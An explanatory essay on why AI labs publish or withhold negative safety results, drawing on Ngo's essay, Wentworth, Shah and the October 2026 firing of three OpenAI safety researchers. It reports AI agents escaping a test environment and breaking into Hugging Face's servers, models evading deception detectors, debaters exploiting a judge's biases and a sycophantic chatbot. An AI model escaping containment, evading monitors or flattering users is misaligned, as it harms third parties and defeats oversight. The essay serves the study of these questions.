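One commenter, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, wrote that the company then monitored all external communications to protect confidential information and avoid bad publicity. If a request looked likely to cause controversy, staff would refuse it, edit the content or train the speaker. They advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and move on to benefits for health and climate. After months of internal lobbying, the safety team could publish more, though still mostly positive material.

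The commenter blamed middle layers of the organisation that didn't understand the technology well, not its leaders, and said that conditions steadily improved. The account is credible, since the commenter was describing their own former department and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But it is one person's memory, and it concerns interviews and public statements more than the approval of scientific papers. A department that avoids all controversy would also have held back both warnings that AI is dangerous and admissions that a safeguard doesn't work.

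The same thread contains evidence that OpenAI delayed a paper. Ngo had criticized Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more data and computing power. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the criticism and marked the retraction in the essay. The paper reported a great success, so a long delay doesn't imply that a result was embarrassing.

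Sam Marks, who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote that he publishes less than he used to and that this is "maybe a bad sign". He explained that much of the work is dull, such as getting an obvious technique to work in Anthropic's own training system, and that some of it would reveal proprietary information. Some also makes models more valuable, and he would have to argue for publishing it against colleagues who want Anthropic to win commercially or who worry about speeding up competitors. His account is more believable because it doesn't flatter his employer.

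Other work goes unpublished even though no one forbids publication. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and says neither went very far. He also recalls that a DeepMind team spent some time building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which AI agents were to develop intelligence roughly as animals did, by hunting and eating each other. He doesn't think anything came of it. Outsiders learn about projects like these when a former employee happens to mention them, usually without explaining what went wrong.

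### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disagreed publicly over what staff may share with outsiders. OpenAI had dismissed the three and at first said that they had violated its protocols, as CBS News reported on 1 October in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers denied this a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory groups.

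*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three researchers had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The company had brought METR in to investigate how a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from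 materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The researchers have careers to protect and OpenAI has a reputation to protect, so neither account is disinterested. The public statements don't establish whether the researchers shared something they should have kept private, which is the main factual question.

The dispute is about how freely employees can disagree at OpenAI, not about a suppressed theorem or experiment. It still matters for negative results, because unfavourable findings reach the public partly through outside evaluators. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with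 an evaluator are safe, and may say less.

### Cheap and costly disclosures

Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. According to Chan, OpenAI itself revealed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a damaging admission. But Hugging Face, as the victim, might have traced the attack anyway, and OpenAI would then have looked worse for keeping quiet.

Failures differ greatly in what they cost to disclose:

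| Failure | Main cost of disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A research method the laboratory has dropped | Time to write it up | DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders |
| A research goal that proved too ambitious | Some embarrassment | Anthropic's interpretability update |
| A modest flaw in a new model, with a partial fix | Some lost customers | A chatbot that is slightly too quick to agree with users |
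| An incident that harmed another company | Reputation, perhaps legal claims | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| An unrepaired safeguard on a product in use | Attackers can exploit it at once | A jailbreak that still works |

DeepMind's researchers lost little by reporting that a simple probe had beaten their sparse autoencoders, since no product was sold on the promise that autoencoders worked. But a lab may not disclose a failure even when doing so would cause it little harm. An account of why Gaia failed would probably have done DeepMind no harm, but it would have taken somebody weeks to write.

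A company can reasonably keep the details of a broken safeguard secret, because publishing them would help attackers. But it can use the same argument to stay silent long after it has fixed the problem. Computer-security researchers often deal with this by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fixed period. Without a similar deadline, companies will voluntarily disclose many abandoned methods but few failed safeguards, and a lack of published failures will be poor evidence that the safeguards work.

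Researchers can speak more freely about a type of method than about a particular product. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 200 people that its publisher, the nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted in March 2026. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind showed how training a model against detectors for signs of deception in its internal activity can backfire, and classified the ways models evade those detectors. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. Charlie Steiner had raised that worry on the Alignment Forum a year earlier. The institute had itself sketched a safety case based on debate.

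At the same meeting, Christopher Summerfield, who works at Oxford and at the same institute, argued that research on scheming by AI systems may mislead because its methods are circular. He made this deflationary argument about danger even though the institute is a government body set up to study such dangers and might be expected to favour alarming evidence.

### Ngo on motivated reasoning

In his essay, Ngo mainly argues that incentives affect what researchers believe as well as what they publish. For years, he writes, people at AI companies justified their work by claiming that it advanced alignment more than AI capabilities. Such a claim depends on what would have happened without the work. Nobody can observe that, so someone who already wants to do a project can usually imagine a scenario in which it helps.

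One of Ngo's examples is the argument from "overhangs". If easy improvements remain undiscovered, someone may later find them all at once and cause a sudden jump, so it might be safer to use them up now. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whatever they were speeding up, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. That assumption fails if safety researchers find reasons to accelerate every input, because no input is left to limit progress.

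A commenter replied that this misstates the argument. Faster progress now brings powerful AI sooner, but with fewer chips in the world then, the most dangerous stage might last longer and leave more time for safety work. So the argument can't be dismissed as an excuse, though it depends on how quickly the supply of chips grows and whether early AI progress speeds up that growth.

Ngo also says that people were too afraid of criticizing the powerful to challenge bad arguments in public. His best evidence is that, while writing the essay, he reread an old post on the lack of criticism of AI companies and found he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

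He has his own interests, since he is promoting a different kind of research and hopes to recruit talented people to it. He acknowledges that he is arguing for sacrifice while living comfortably, with money and prestige from his time at OpenAI, and says this should make readers more sceptical. One commenter added that his contrarian writing has probably brought him more respect than his old job did.

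Ngo cited an OpenAI finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of an ordinarily trained model more than 100 times its size. He took this as a sign that the training method had been important to ChatGPT's success, a role Christiano had played down in a retrospective. Beth Barnes thought the finding was probably inflated because the model had been trained to please the same group of raters who judged the answers. When pressed, Ngo accepted that correcting for this could bring the figure "a long way down", but he maintained that Christiano should at least have discussed the finding.

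Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most company research, had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on human feedback. Yudkowsky said he liked it because the researchers had realized their method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had then measured how much it did, which he called "unprecedented" for its time. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet.

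### Replies from inside and outside the companies

Marks agreed that he followed much the same policy as Christiano, and said he would change the policy if it had made the world worse. But he wanted a careful estimate of the benefits as well as the harms. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. If so, Ngo can't show that the research did net harm either, and his case has to rest on how people argued.

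Marks also defended starting with simple methods. If researchers had skipped ordinary human feedback and gone straight to debate, they couldn't have known whether debate added anything. For sparse autoencoders, the linear probe was the simple method to compare against.

A different commenter thought that honest disagreement explained more than self-deception did. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of alignment research will worry much less about making them more capable, whatever their employer pays. But people can also come to hold a convenient belief sincerely.

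Someone who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI remembered arguing against a colleague's claim that letting a model browse the web would make it more honest. So at least some staff objected at the time, but they did so inside the company, where outsiders couldn't learn from the argument.

Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, described what happened when his group did what Ngo recommends. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published nothing about these ideas and worked on theory instead. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. For the next few years the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since improved. Kulveit would benefit from more support for groups like his, but the difficulty is real, because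 anyone can claim to have held back a good idea and donors have no easy way to check.

### Wentworth on easy problems

John Wentworth had made a related criticism in December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compared researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small results, and keeps his funding because funders can see that he is making progress on something, even if it doesn't matter.

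This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and in each funding period 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones get results. If funders renew only those with results, 5 people remain on hard problems and 30 on easy ones after one period. After two periods, 18 remain on easy problems and probably nobody on hard ones. This would happen without any dishonesty, even if the hard problems were the only ones that mattered.

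Wentworth thought that companies select ideas in a similar way. In his hypothetical, the head of a laboratory hears from two safety thinkers and adopts the views of the one whose theory is easier to reconcile with racing ahead. He also believed that many researchers instinctively turn away from a hard problem when they see no way to start, and justify doing so afterwards. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD.

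He assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and referred doubters to other posts. He also leads a theoretical programme that competes for people and money. His example doesn't fit the history of debate very well, because Barnes and Christiano published the hidden-error problem in their own method without having a solution. It fits ARC better, because ARC moved from eliciting latent knowledge to a goal on which it could make measurable progress.

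LessWrong members who later reviewed the post disagreed sharply about it. One said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in a leading training programme, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible choice of tractable problems. Another disliked his "armchair psychologizing". A third found the account of selection insightful, but thought that people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity instead of working directly on the central problem.

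### Shah on useful theory

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave theorists almost the opposite advice in a keynote at the London workshop. According to the summary in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, he argued that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how companies train and deploy AI. He thought theory was most useful when it addressed topics practitioners care about, made testable predictions, offered concrete solutions, and accounted for the computing required and the difficulty of implementation.

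Many positive results on shutdown and debate would do badly by this standard. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs a debater that nobody can run, and Nayebi's multi-round guarantee covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Some deflationary theorems do better. Li and colleagues' lower bound gives the minimum number of questions a checker must ask about a fragile argument, so an engineer can work out in advance when debate will require too many questions to be practical.

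Shah's colleagues are the practitioners who would use such theory, so his advice favours what a company laboratory needs now. Wentworth might reply that practitioners care most about whatever is easiest to study. A theorist could still accept the demand for testable predictions without letting companies choose the topic. The resampling theorem, for example, had no practical use but was precise enough to refute.

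### Telling bad incentives from changes of mind

An organisation may drop a line of research because it learned that the idea was bad, or because of money or fear. Its own explanation will often sound the same in both cases, so readers need other evidence to tell which reason applies.

A statement made beforehand would be the most useful evidence. Ngo suggests that people publish the beliefs an important decision depends on, and disclose when one of those beliefs turns out to be false or their reasons change. In 2018 Soares wrote that many people at MIRI had models of which short-term achievements would indicate progress. If MIRI had published a list of those achievements, readers could have compared it with what had happened by 2020, even without seeing the research.

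If researchers follow incentives, they should move towards money and prestige, while honest changes of mind should sometimes take them the other way. A commenter noted that Christiano and Jacob Hilton had both left OpenAI for the much smaller ARC, which is hard to explain by a love of status. Ngo replied that people who have already spent several years at a company gain less by staying. Both explanations fit the same career, so a few individual moves can't show which is right.

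Company records could provide much more evidence of whether laboratories hold back unfavourable papers. Suppose a laboratory logged every paper that its researchers submitted for approval, and someone independent marked each one as good or bad news for the company. If the laboratory approved 45 of 50 favourable papers and only 35 of 50 unfavourable ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in 100 such comparisons. With ten papers of each kind, approving nine favourable and seven unfavourable ones would be very weak evidence of bias. The comparison would also need to exclude papers that reveal a working attack, because a company has good reason to delay those whether or not it wants to suppress bad news.

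An approval log would not include papers people never wrote because they expected a refusal. Regular anonymous surveys could record whether staff had recently held back a finding or a criticism, and why. If OpenAI had such answers from before and after October 2026, comparing them would show whether the dismissals had the effect the three researchers feared.
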